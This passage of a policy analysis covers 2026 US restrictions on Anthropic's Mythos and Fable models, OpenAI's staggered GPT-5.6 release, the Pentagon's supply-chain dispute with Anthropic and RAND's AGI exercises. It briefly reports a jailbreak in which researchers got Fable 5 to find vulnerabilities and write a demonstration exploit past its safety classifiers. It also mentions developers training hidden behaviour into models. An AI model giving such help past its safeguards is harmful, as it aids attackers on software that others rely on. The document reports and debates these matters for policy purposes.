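Merging the laboratories would not make Taiwan any safer, and Hadshar and Davidson suggest that it could make the island less safe. China might blockade Taiwan to slow down an American project. That would also cut China off from American-designed chips made there, but Beijing has already been turning many of those away to protect Huawei, so it would have less to lose. By contrast, subsidies for chip-packaging plants in America would protect every laboratory, whether the country had one or five.

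## The 2026 restrictions on the Mythos and Fable models

A country can lose access to its best AI models without any theft or attack if its own government orders a company to stop supplying them. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department barred foreigners from accessing Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

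### Anthropic's limited release of Mythos

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The company said the model could find and exploit software vulnerabilities, the flaws that let attackers into a system, better than all but the most skilled human specialists. Anthropic offered the model only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, with up to $100 million in usage credits (Quartz, 2026).

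Amazon's cloud division, AWS, offered Claude Mythos Preview only to organisations on an approved list. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) explains that companies critical to the internet and maintainers of open-source software came first, so that they could strengthen their code. The security case for giving defenders a head start is that an attacker has the advantage if both learn of a flaw on the same day, because the attacker can use it at once while the defender has to write a repair, test it and get it to every user.

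Anthropic later extended Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries. On 9 June it released two versions of a newer model. Mythos 5 went only to trusted Glasswing partners, while Fable 5, the same model with stronger safeguards, went on general sale. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that less than three months earlier Anthropic had believed no existing safeguards were sufficient for such a release.

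Classifiers are among the most important safeguards. These smaller AI systems check requests and answers and block any that look like help with an attack. Anthropic set Fable 5's classifiers to block many harmless requests too, which leaves a margin for error. Much of the burden falls on defenders, because a request to find a flaw can look the same whether the user wants to repair it or exploit it.

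### The executive order of 2 June

The White House was meanwhile planning its own early access. President Trump was due to sign an executive order on AI and cybersecurity on 21 May but cancelled hours before the ceremony. "We're leading China," he told reporters, adding that he did not want to get in the way of that lead (quoted in Sheehan). The cancellation reportedly followed calls from David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, and other technology industry figures (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*).

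The May draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a new model before the developer shared it with other partners. Some industry officials had wanted 14 days, according to an analysis by the Washington firm BGR (2026). On 2 June, Trump signed a version that allowed up to 30 days. The argument that rules help China seems to have shortened the maximum review by two months before the review had been tried.

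Under the official text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of models' hacking ability to decide which ones count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The text puts public release after this partner release, whereas Sheehan and others describe the period as 30 days before public release. The public could therefore wait more than 30 days for a model if its developer takes part. Because participation is voluntary, a developer could also decline and release its model without any wait.

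The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents the order as a way to protect critical systems without burdening innovators. Besides the testing scheme, the order set up a clearinghouse where government and industry would find software flaws and coordinate repairs. It also directed officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain AI tools for defence.

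The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out several weaknesses in the order. Major developers might decline to take part, the definition of a covered model might be too narrow, and 30 days might be too short to find the dangers. The order also relied on existing budgets. Federal computer systems would hold details of unreleased models and cyber threats, which would make those systems a valuable new target for hackers. This would be a smaller version of the single point of failure that critics see in a national AGI project.

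The order's section on frontier models neither authorises nor forbids mandatory licensing. Another clause preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws. The Commerce Department used one of those powers, export control, ten days later.

### The directive of 12 June

Anthropic received the directive at 5.21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive covered every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own employees. It took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed the Commerce Department sent the letter.

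Anthropic said the letter did not explain the security concern in detail. The risk-analysis company RANE (2026) reports that Amazon had told the administration about a jailbreak, a technique for getting past a model's safeguards, and that the White House worried about China's access. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were the same underlying model, so only safeguards kept paying customers from using hacking abilities that Anthropic would not sell openly. Officials who did not know how serious the jailbreak was had a reason to cut off access before investigating.

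Anthropic thought the jailbreak was minor. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that demonstrated an attack. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight of the other models the company tested, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, could produce the same demonstration. If Anthropic is right, the directive did not deny China anything that appeared in Amazon's report.

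That comparison covers only what Amazon's researchers demonstrated, and a foreign intelligence agency might have got further. Anthropic also had a strong commercial interest in playing down the problem. But British and American officials and private experts had spent thousands of hours testing the safeguards before release, and none had found a universal jailbreak, one that would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities.

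Even if the danger was serious, nationality was a poor basis for the ban. Chinese companies had already used thousands of fraudulent accounts to copy American models, so they had practice disguising who they were. Taken literally, the directive also locked out the foreign staff of Britain's AI Security Institute, which had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. By then Anthropic had worked with officials on a new classifier, which Anthropic said blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocked a larger number of harmless coding requests. Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to new models, prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks, and computing power for testing.

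### The limits on GPT-5.6

Before OpenAI released its next model, GPT-5.6, two White House offices asked the company to offer it only to a small group of approved partners at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. The administration believed a staggered release would let intelligence agencies identify threats before criminals and hostile governments got the model, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026).

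OpenAI began a preview of GPT-5.6 for about 20 companies on 26 June, as Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported. CAISI, the federal testing centre, evaluated the model, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions, according to Quartz (2026). The full release followed on 9 July.

OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) objected to making such a process the long-term default because it kept the best tools from ordinary users, cyber defenders and foreign partners. OpenAI also found GPT-5.6 better at finding and repairing flaws than at carrying out complete attacks. In tests on two web browsers, the model identified flaws and some building blocks of an attack but did not produce a working attack by itself.

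A White House official denied that the government had cleared the release, saying "No such permission is required or granted," according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). That may be legally correct, but OpenAI received the request while a competitor's two best models were under export controls, so refusing would have looked risky.

| Model | Who imposed the limit | Who had access | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
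| Mythos Preview and later Mythos models | Anthropic | Vetted organisations | From 7 April; still in place in December |
| Fable 5 | Commerce Department | No customers | 19 days, to 1 July |
| Mythos 5 | Commerce Department | No customers for 14 days, then some American organisations | 18 days, to 30 June |
| GPT-5.6 | OpenAI, at the White House's request | About 20 companies | 13 days, to 9 July |

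These dates provide a rare measure of how much time federal intervention takes. The 13-day limit on GPT-5.6 equalled 14% of the 93-day American lead in Raschka's comparison, and the 19-day withdrawal of Fable 5 equalled 20%. OpenAI could keep using its model for research throughout. Anthropic was worse off because the directive also stopped its foreign employees from using the company's best models in their work.

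### What the directive cost

Alvin Graylin of Stanford University and Jon Rosenwasser, a former budget official for American intelligence, argue against the directive in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (2026). They point out that up to 70% of the technical staff at leading American laboratories are foreign-born. The directive must have locked out a smaller share, since many foreign-born researchers have become American citizens, but it was still a strange way to protect a lead that depends on those researchers.

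Customers lost Fable 5 on a Friday evening with no notice, though they could switch to Anthropic's older models, which the directive did not cover. Any foreign business that had just built Fable 5 into its products learned that an American official could remove it without warning. Anthropic said the model was "deployed to hundreds of millions of people" and argued that applying the same standard to every company would stop almost all new releases.

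Competitors used this in their advertising. The day after the directive, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, a model that any business could download and run on its own computers. Japan's Sakana promised "frontier capability without the risk of export controls" with Fugu Ultra. Even Palantir, an American defence contractor, published a post urging customers to use open-weight models to control their own fate.

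Graylin and Rosenwasser treat the timing as no coincidence, and the slogans probably were a response to the directive. But the models cannot have been developed in response to it, since no company trains a competitive model overnight. The slogans are also not evidence that customers switched providers.

Graylin and Rosenwasser cite usage data from OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many companies' models. Chinese open-weight models rose from less than 2% of its traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of use among the top models in 2026. Most of that growth must have come before June, and the low price of Chinese models is enough to explain much of it. Measuring the directive's effect would require comparing foreign customers' use of American models before and after 12 June with the existing trend. Graylin and Rosenwasser do not do this, so their claim of a lasting loss of trust is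 plausible but unproven.

### Non-proliferation and resilience

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued against this kind of restriction a year earlier in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They said governments should reject non-proliferation and invest in resilience.

Much of Narayanan and Kapoor's case rests on the fact that a model has little information about its user. Someone planning to defraud a company's employees by email might ask a model to summarise public profiles and then to write a persuasive message. Each request is innocent in itself, and a marketing department might make the same ones. Accepting such requests would help the criminal, but refusing them all would make the model useless to honest customers. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore rely mainly on email filters, secure browsers and staff training,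 which work regardless of who wrote the message or what tool they used.

They also warn that limits on AI can weaken defenders more than attackers. A hostile state can train its own hacking model, while a hospital or a volunteer who maintains free software has to use what companies will sell.

In May 2026, shortly before Trump signed the order, Kapoor and Narayanan applied the argument to Mythos in another essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They wrote, "Nonproliferation is brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint." For nuclear weapons, that chokepoint is enriched uranium, which is hard to make and hide. AI has no physical equivalent, because the main techniques are public and rivals catch up within months. A breakthrough that made training cheaper could defeat the strategy at once, and the damage would be worse if the country had neglected its other defences.

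Kapoor and Narayanan predicted that governments trying to maintain non-proliferation would need ever broader restrictions, first on chips, then on open weights and even online access to models. The directive restricted online access within weeks. It also had all three features that they think call for an especially strong justification: it guarded against harm that had not yet occurred, placed the burden on a company and its customers rather than attackers, and bypassed the normal lawmaking process.

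But they accept that limiting access can help for a short time. They rated voluntary testing before release as a fairly mild measure that could give defenders time to prepare. Restricting one company takes a single letter, but they acknowledge that resilience is hard to achieve, because it needs money, new laws and cooperation between many agencies, and the American government has been poor at all of these.

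Supporters of restrictions can use this concession to argue for a delay. Teenagers could bring down major websites on the early internet, before companies made it much safer by repairing browsers and operating systems. A similar period with Mythos-class models could do more damage, since hospitals and power grids now depend on software. If building resilience takes years and the capability would otherwise spread in weeks, even a delay of several months is valuable.

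Anthropic's vetting programme also partly addresses the argument about context. A company that has checked who its customers are can distinguish a hospital's security team from a criminal gang, which a classifier cannot do from a request alone. But a small organisation may lack the time or the connections to get through vetting.

Narayanan and Kapoor think the choice between the two strategies is hardest if AI might escape human control. Concentrating AI in a few hands might then help contain it, but would increase the dangers of monopoly and abuse of power. Spreading AI widely would reduce those dangers but might make it harder to contain. They prefer resilience because they consider uncontrollable AI a speculative risk. Someone who thought loss of control was likely would have reason to accept more concentration.

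### What defenders gained

By June, Mythos had found 23,019 software issues, of which 6,202 were of high or critical severity, according to InfoQ (2026). This is good evidence that early access gave defenders flaws to work on. But these figures are for issues found, not repaired, and anyone running the next capable model could still exploit an unrepaired flaw.

Defenders had about five months before other developers matched the Mythos models. The Zhipu model that the House committees cite was about five months behind Mythos Preview, and Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is comparable to Mythos 5, 148 days after Mythos 5 was released. After that, restricting American models could not keep Mythos 5's level of ability from anyone.

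The benefit of those months depends mainly on how fast organisations repair flaws. If they start with the 6,202 serious flaws and repair 10% of the remainder each month, about 3,700 are left after five months. Restricting the model for a sixth month would reduce that to about 3,300, whereas repairing 30% a month would leave about 1,000 after five. The true rates are unknown, but the example shows why a head start is worth little unless a government also pays for repairs, and why the lack of a budget in the June order matters.

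The directive interrupted the defensive work that Anthropic's limited release had made possible. American Glasswing partners lost Mythos 5 for 14 days, about a tenth of the 148-day head start. Foreign partners lost it for longer, and on 30 June Anthropic was still discussing their access with the government. They may have been able to continue with Mythos Preview, which the directive did not mention. But flaws in foreign software also endanger Americans who use it, so excluding the foreign partners made the United States somewhat less safe.

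Anthropic kept its own limits on access to Mythos after the government removed the export controls. In September it released Fable 5.1 to the public but Mythos 5.1 only to vetted partners (Axios, *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026). By December, security teams and life scientists could apply for access to Mythos 5.2 through verification programmes, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

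### Amodei's support for binding tests

Days before the directive, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked Congress to give the government power to block unsafe models. Amodei explains in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that until 2026 Anthropic had supported transparency laws such as SB 53 because nobody knew enough about the dangers to write good tests for them. He thinks Mythos Preview showed that the dangers were real, and wrote that it was "time to go beyond transparency".

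The proposal is based on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft before they carry passengers. Qualified outsiders would test each model above a threshold of computing power for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. Unlike OpenAI's blueprint, the proposal would let the government block or reverse a release if the risks were unacceptable, with protections against political favouritism.

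Graylin and Rosenwasser see this as the collapse of the argument that American laboratories cannot slow down because China will not. But Amodei has not given up on the contest with China. The essay also calls for tighter chip controls and compares a country three years behind in powerful AI to medieval swordsmen facing modern marines. Amodei now thinks the United States can accept binding tests at home while it holds China back.

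A law of this kind might have produced a better decision in June. Anthropic objected that the directive did not come from a transparent process "grounded in technical facts", and a statute could have required officials to show their evidence. But pre-release tests would probably not have prevented the crisis, because Fable 5 had already undergone extensive testing when Amazon's researchers found the jailbreak. Officials would still have needed to decide whether a flaw discovered after release justified a recall.

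Anthropic has begun drafting a scale for that decision with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would rate a jailbreak by how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could discover it. By Anthropic's account, the June jailbreak would score low on the first measure. Companies should not write the scale alone, since they would use it to judge their own failures.

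The compute threshold is another weakness. The essay does not specify a number, and the threshold in SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act would exempt most of Anthropic's own 2026 models.

### Independent programmes in other countries

The directive treated allies the same as rivals. Amodei wants democracies to form a coalition that shares chips, safety standards and the benefits of AI. After June, a foreign government would have reason to ask what would guarantee its access.

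Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) had warned of this problem seven months earlier in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, a memo whose 29 authors include the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. They argue that "bridge powers", mid-sized economies with AI expertise but no frontier developer, must choose between two bad options. If these countries rely on American or Chinese models, the supplier can cut them off, withhold its best versions or impose harsher terms. If they refuse, they fall behind economically and militarily.

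Abecassis and colleagues propose that these countries build frontier models together. Training costs about the same whether a model serves one country or twenty, so it makes sense to share the cost. They project that a leading training run will cost $1.1 billion in 2026 and $6.6 billion in 2028, and that the cost of the computing cluster behind it will rise from $5.7 billion to $20.6 billion. They doubt that any one bridge power could keep up with these costs. They cite CERN, Europe's particle physics laboratory, and the aircraft maker Airbus as precedents for joint projects.

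The case that the project is feasible is weaker than the case for wanting it. According to the memo, the United States had computing power equal to about 1,079,000 H100 chips in October 2025, compared with 79,000 for the other six G7 members combined. The six countries' total is about the same as Epoch AI's later estimate for Huawei's Horinger campus alone. The memo argues that DeepSeek and the French company Mistral came close to the frontier with less money. But American companies and officials say DeepSeek did so partly by copying American models' answers, a method that would leave the project dependent on those models.

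The memo also says that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. That count includes people who left for California long ago and may not want to return. High salaries and an attractive mission might persuade some of them, but the figure shows only that potential candidates exist.

Europe has started work on large AI data centres. The memo expected five "gigafactories", each with more than 100,000 AI chips, by 2027. In November 2026 European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said that Europe planned seven for about €30 billion, according to Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team*. Each would cost a little over €4 billion, which is less than the memo's estimated cost of a leading cluster in 2026 and far less than its estimate for 2028. The plan would cost roughly a twentieth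 of the $725 billion that Graylin and Rosenwasser expect the largest data-centre companies to spend on AI in 2026 alone.

Most governments that want independence from Washington have adapted a downloadable model, which is cheaper than training their own. Singapore's national model is built on Alibaba's Qwen, as are K2-Think in the United Arab Emirates and a model that Rio de Janeiro's city government published two days after the directive. Nobody can withdraw a downloaded copy, and a model three months behind the best is good enough for most purposes. Both facts weaken the argument for spending tens of billions on a new one.

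Abecassis and colleagues answer that copying the leaders is not safe in the long run. Some open models come with licences that limit military use, and governments may stop companies from publishing weights once models become dangerous enough. China's draft export controls of October 2026 make the second warning more credible, although the proposed exemptions for open models were broad.

A successful partnership would reduce its members' exposure to a cut-off and give the world another independent source of frontier AI. It would also create another set of weights for spies to steal and make any American attempt at non-proliferation harder to sustain. The members would be centralising their own AI development, since they would put most of their chips and researchers into one project. They would still need to buy most of those chips from Nvidia, under export rules that the US government can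 change.

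## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Trump administration had already acted against Anthropic before the June directive. In March 2026 the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, declared the company a supply chain risk after Anthropic refused to let the armed forces use Claude for every lawful purpose. The dispute is the clearest example so far of what can go wrong when a state relies on AI it does not own.

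### The two uses Anthropic refused

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what followed, mostly from undisputed facts. After 18 months of vetting, the Pentagon cleared Anthropic for top-secret work. In July 2025 it gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms for military users allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive hacking, but had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

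In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude in place of its existing restrictions. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system could choose and attack a target without a human decision. On surveillance, Anthropic argued that AI makes possible practices that existing law was not written to address. If that is right, a promise to obey the law would not rule out the surveillance the company feared. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if the two sides could not agree.

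### Why the Pentagon refused

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth objected on principle to any supplier having a say over military operations. In January 2026 he ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract. At a meeting on 24 February he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had not raised them and that no supplier would ever hold a veto over the department. Anthropic had until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise the Pentagon would either designate it a supply-chain risk, which implied that it was too dangerous to use, or compel its services under the Defense Production Act, which implied that the Pentagon could not do without it.

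In a memo of 2 March, Under Secretary Emil Michael also warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. He cited an incident in which an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), media reports identified the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Amodei had since told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use.

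Michael later said that at a meeting in December, Anthropic's leaders had suggested officials phone the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. If accurate, this account is the Pentagon's best evidence, because a commander under attack cannot wait for a supplier to decide. But Michael gave these details only after Anthropic had sued.

In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. Thayer objects to a supplier taking the business and keeping control over lawful military uses, because commanders then cannot be sure what the system will do.

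### What a designation does

On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. The formal designations followed in early March, under two laws.

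| | Section 3252 of the defence procurement code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage, maliciously add unwanted functions to, or otherwise "subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously add unwanted functions to, take data from, or otherwise "manipulate" a product |
| What officials can block | Supplies for national security systems | Contracts with the supplier, and subcontracts that use it in work for the agency |
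| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| Outcome | Set aside, 27 August 2026 | Upheld 2–1, 25 September 2026 |

Neither law goes as far as Hegseth's announcement. Under either law, for example, an aircraft manufacturer could not use Claude in work for the Pentagon but could still use it to design airliners.

Customers reacted to the announcement before any court had examined it. More than 100 businesses contacted Anthropic to ask what they risked by dealing with it. One partner switched to another company's model for a Food and Drug Administration contract unrelated to defence. Trade associations told the California court that their members had to rebuild products that contained Claude. Anthropic predicted that the full set of measures would cost it at least half its defence-related revenue and several billion dollars of its total revenue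 for 2026. Anthropic had reason to estimate its losses generously because it was suing over them, but the customers' reaction shows that the label does damage well beyond the contracts it legally covers.

### The California ruling

Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures in March and ruled in August that they were unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. Anthropic's two restrictions had been in force for two years, during which the Pentagon gave the company high security clearances and praised its work. Officials did not mention a supply-chain risk until the negotiations had reached the press. In his memo, Michael cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason for the designation. Yet on 4 March, the day Anthropic received the formal notice, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract, writing that "we are very close here".

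Lin also found no technical basis for the fear of sabotage. A copy of Claude on the Pentagon's systems does not change, and Anthropic cannot alter it, shut it down or see how officials use it. To change its behaviour, Anthropic has to train a new version, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before anyone uses it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are hard to inspect, and its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic.

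Lin ruled that officials had also denied Anthropic a fair chance to respond and that the company did not fit the definition in section 3252. The Pentagon remained free to buy from another company.

### The appeals court ruling and the dissent

Under the 2018 Act, challenges go directly to the appeals court in Washington. That court had refused in April to suspend the second designation while the case continued, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation* (2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the judges weighed a limited financial loss for one company against the prospect of courts managing how the military obtains AI during a war.

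In September the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) upheld that designation. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the Act covers any person who might manipulate a product to deny some of its functions, whatever the motive. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, and those restrictions had stopped government users more than once. In 2025, for example, the commercial version refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic helped fix the problem.

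Anthropic answered that it had no "kill switch". The majority replied that the military will need new versions of Claude, and that Anthropic decides how each one behaves. On free speech, the majority found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions. It also found that the lack of advance notice did not matter because Anthropic could object afterwards. The Pentagon had considered those objections and reaffirmed the designation on 3 June (Foretek, 2026, *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*).

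The courts could reach opposite results partly because section 3252 requires an adversary and the 2018 Act does not. The appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of section 3252, the narrower law. But the two courts also disagree about why the government acted, which the difference in the laws' wording does not explain.

The majority is right that testing cannot remove all the risk. The Pentagon could reject a new version that refused too much, but it would have to keep an old model while rivals improved theirs. A developer could also train in hidden behaviour that the tests missed. Both dangers exist with every private supplier, since all the leading developers train their models to refuse some requests. A competitor may offer the Pentagon better terms than Anthropic, but it will still control how its models are trained.

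Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Henderson concluded that "manipulate" in the Act means deliberate subversion by deceptive means, because the word is listed after sabotage and malicious functions. Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly in a contract. Henderson also warned that the next supplier would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same label. At the hearing in May, Henderson had called the designation "a spectacular overreach by the government", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

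Frazier (2026) likewise argues in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that Congress's statements about the Act point to a narrower meaning than the dictionary definitions the majority relied on. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an article from the technology trade association CCIA, warns that the ruling creates uncertainty for any commercial company that wants defence work.

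On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case. Morse bases this on a small sample of three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings in favour of the executive. The designation under the 2018 Act stays in force in the meantime.

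### How far the military relied on Claude

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February, the day after Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude. Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* reports that the American military has confirmed using such tools in the war and says humans make the final decisions. One was Maven, a Palantir system that helps find and select targets. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) says Maven helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time, but nobody has established publicly what Claude contributed to any particular strike.

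The Pentagon gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, and a military that needs six months to change suppliers cannot do so during a battle. But the copies already on its systems would have kept working if Anthropic had stopped supplying it, so the Pentagon risked losing future versions and technical help much more than it risked a sudden shutdown.

Other parts of the government still sought Anthropic's help. In April, while the designation under the 2018 Act was in force, senior White House officials discussed working with the company on Mythos. The National Security Agency and NASA began using Mythos around the same time, according to news reports that Lin cites.

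### The power each side has over the other

A military with only a few capable suppliers has to take their terms seriously. CNAS warned in May 2026 of a gap between AI companies' commercial incentives and the country's security interests. Anthropic's refusal was an unusual example of this gap, because the company put revenue at risk to keep its restrictions. But the Pentagon had little commercial influence, because it had offered at most $100 million a year to a company that had billions of dollars in other sales to lose.

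The designation gave the Pentagon influence over those other sales, which could discourage companies from working with it at all. Suppose a defence contract brings in $100 million a year and a designation would cost the supplier $2 billion. A 5% yearly chance of designation would mean an expected loss of $100 million a year, as much as the contract brings in. The surviving designation is narrower than the measures on which Anthropic based its estimate, so $2 billion may be too high. A start-up with one product and nervous investors might still decide that defence work was not worth the risk.

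Companies that keep supplying the Pentagon may accept whatever it asks. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic, so Hegseth was right that other suppliers were available. But employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, supported Anthropic in the appeals court. A supplier may lose some of the researchers who object to its military work, which would make it more obedient to the Pentagon but leave it with a worse model.

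The Pentagon had tried to avoid this kind of dependence through its contracts. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026) describes an August 2025 guide that told contracting officers how to obtain the rights to modify military AI systems with or without the contractor's participation. Those rights would help with software the Pentagon's own engineers can rewrite, but to retrain a frontier model, the engineers would also need its weights, substantial computing power and researchers who know how the developer trained it.

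### What each remedy would change

There are three main ways to reduce this mutual dependence. The state could own and train the models its armed forces use, either in a military laboratory or by nationalising the developers. The Pentagon could buy from several companies and keep each one ready to replace the others. Or Congress could decide by law which military uses of AI are allowed, so that neither a company nor a defence secretary sets the limits alone.

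| Risk | Full state control | Several suppliers | Terms set by law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling behind a rival | Higher if researchers leave or officials manage research badly | Lower, because the military can switch to the best model | Lower if clear terms attract more suppliers; higher if the law bans a decisive use |
| Theft | Lower if the state guards its models better than companies do | Higher, because more companies hold models adapted for military use | Little change |
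| Loss or outage | No company can withdraw, but one failure may affect everything | Lower, unless the suppliers share a weakness or an objection | Lower, because fewer disputes end in a cut-off |
| Abuse of power at home | Higher, because no outside company can refuse | Higher if officials reward the most compliant supplier | Lower if courts and Congress can check what the military does |
| Accidents and misuse | Higher if secrecy keeps out independent testers | Lower if officials compare models; higher if they choose the one with fewest safeguards | Lower for the uses the law covers |
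| Provoking a rival | Higher, especially if the project looks like a bid for military dominance | Little change | Slightly lower if rivals believe the limits |

Hegseth wanted to end a supplier's power to refuse, and full state control would do that. But that power protects the public when officials want to use AI in ways the law does not yet address, such as combining scattered personal data on millions of Americans. Voters can remove a government that misuses AI in this way only if they know about the surveillance, and the government can keep it secret.

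Having several suppliers would protect the military against a refusal by any one of them, and competition could provide that protection without a designation. But more suppliers would not help if every developer thought its models too unreliable for autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon would then have good reason to ask whether they were right. Buying from several companies also costs more, because officials have to test and maintain systems they may never need.

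Setting terms by law would address the disagreement most directly. Congress could require a human decision before an AI system kills anyone, or permit autonomous weapons that pass certain tests. Either law would be more legitimate than a rule from Anthropic or a clause from Hegseth. However, the law could quickly go out of date, and secrecy would make it hard to enforce. Congress might also permit the uses that Anthropic rejects.

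The law would therefore also have to specify what happens when a company still refuses. It could let the company decline new work without punishment, provided the military could keep the versions it already had for a fixed period. A period of 180 days would give the Pentagon as long to find a replacement as it allowed itself in March. The company would give up little, because a copy of Claude on military systems already runs without Anthropic's help.

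## How RAND's exercises and models weigh a foreign AGI programme

The case against safety rules and the case for a single American project both depend on how much a state would gain by reaching AGI before its rivals. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) points out that AGI's effect on competition between the United States and China has received comparatively little rigorous study. RAND researchers have studied that effect through crisis exercises, game theory and written scenarios.

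### The Two Moonshots exercise

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six runs of Two Moonshots, an exercise in which participants advise the American president during a crisis. They first learn from intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to achieve AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American AI company announces that it has passed a performance threshold it considers AGI, and asks for direct government support.

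RAND designs these exercises for groups of ten to 16 people, chosen for their careers and knowledge (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025, *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*). Rich Girven of RAND says the whole series has involved policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders. In Two Moonshots, a facilitator played the national security adviser and led a discussion of options that the participants' fictional staffs had prepared.

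Participants often recommended capital investment and looser energy regulations to help American companies move faster. They also looked for ways to give laboratories access to proprietary, sensitive or even classified data. None of these measures requires merging the companies or removing safety rules for AI models.

They disagreed about how far to go, and their recommendations followed their beliefs about AGI.

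| Belief | Response it favoured |
|---|---|
| The first state to reach AGI gains a first-mover advantage | Aggressive action that bypasses the government's usual procedures |
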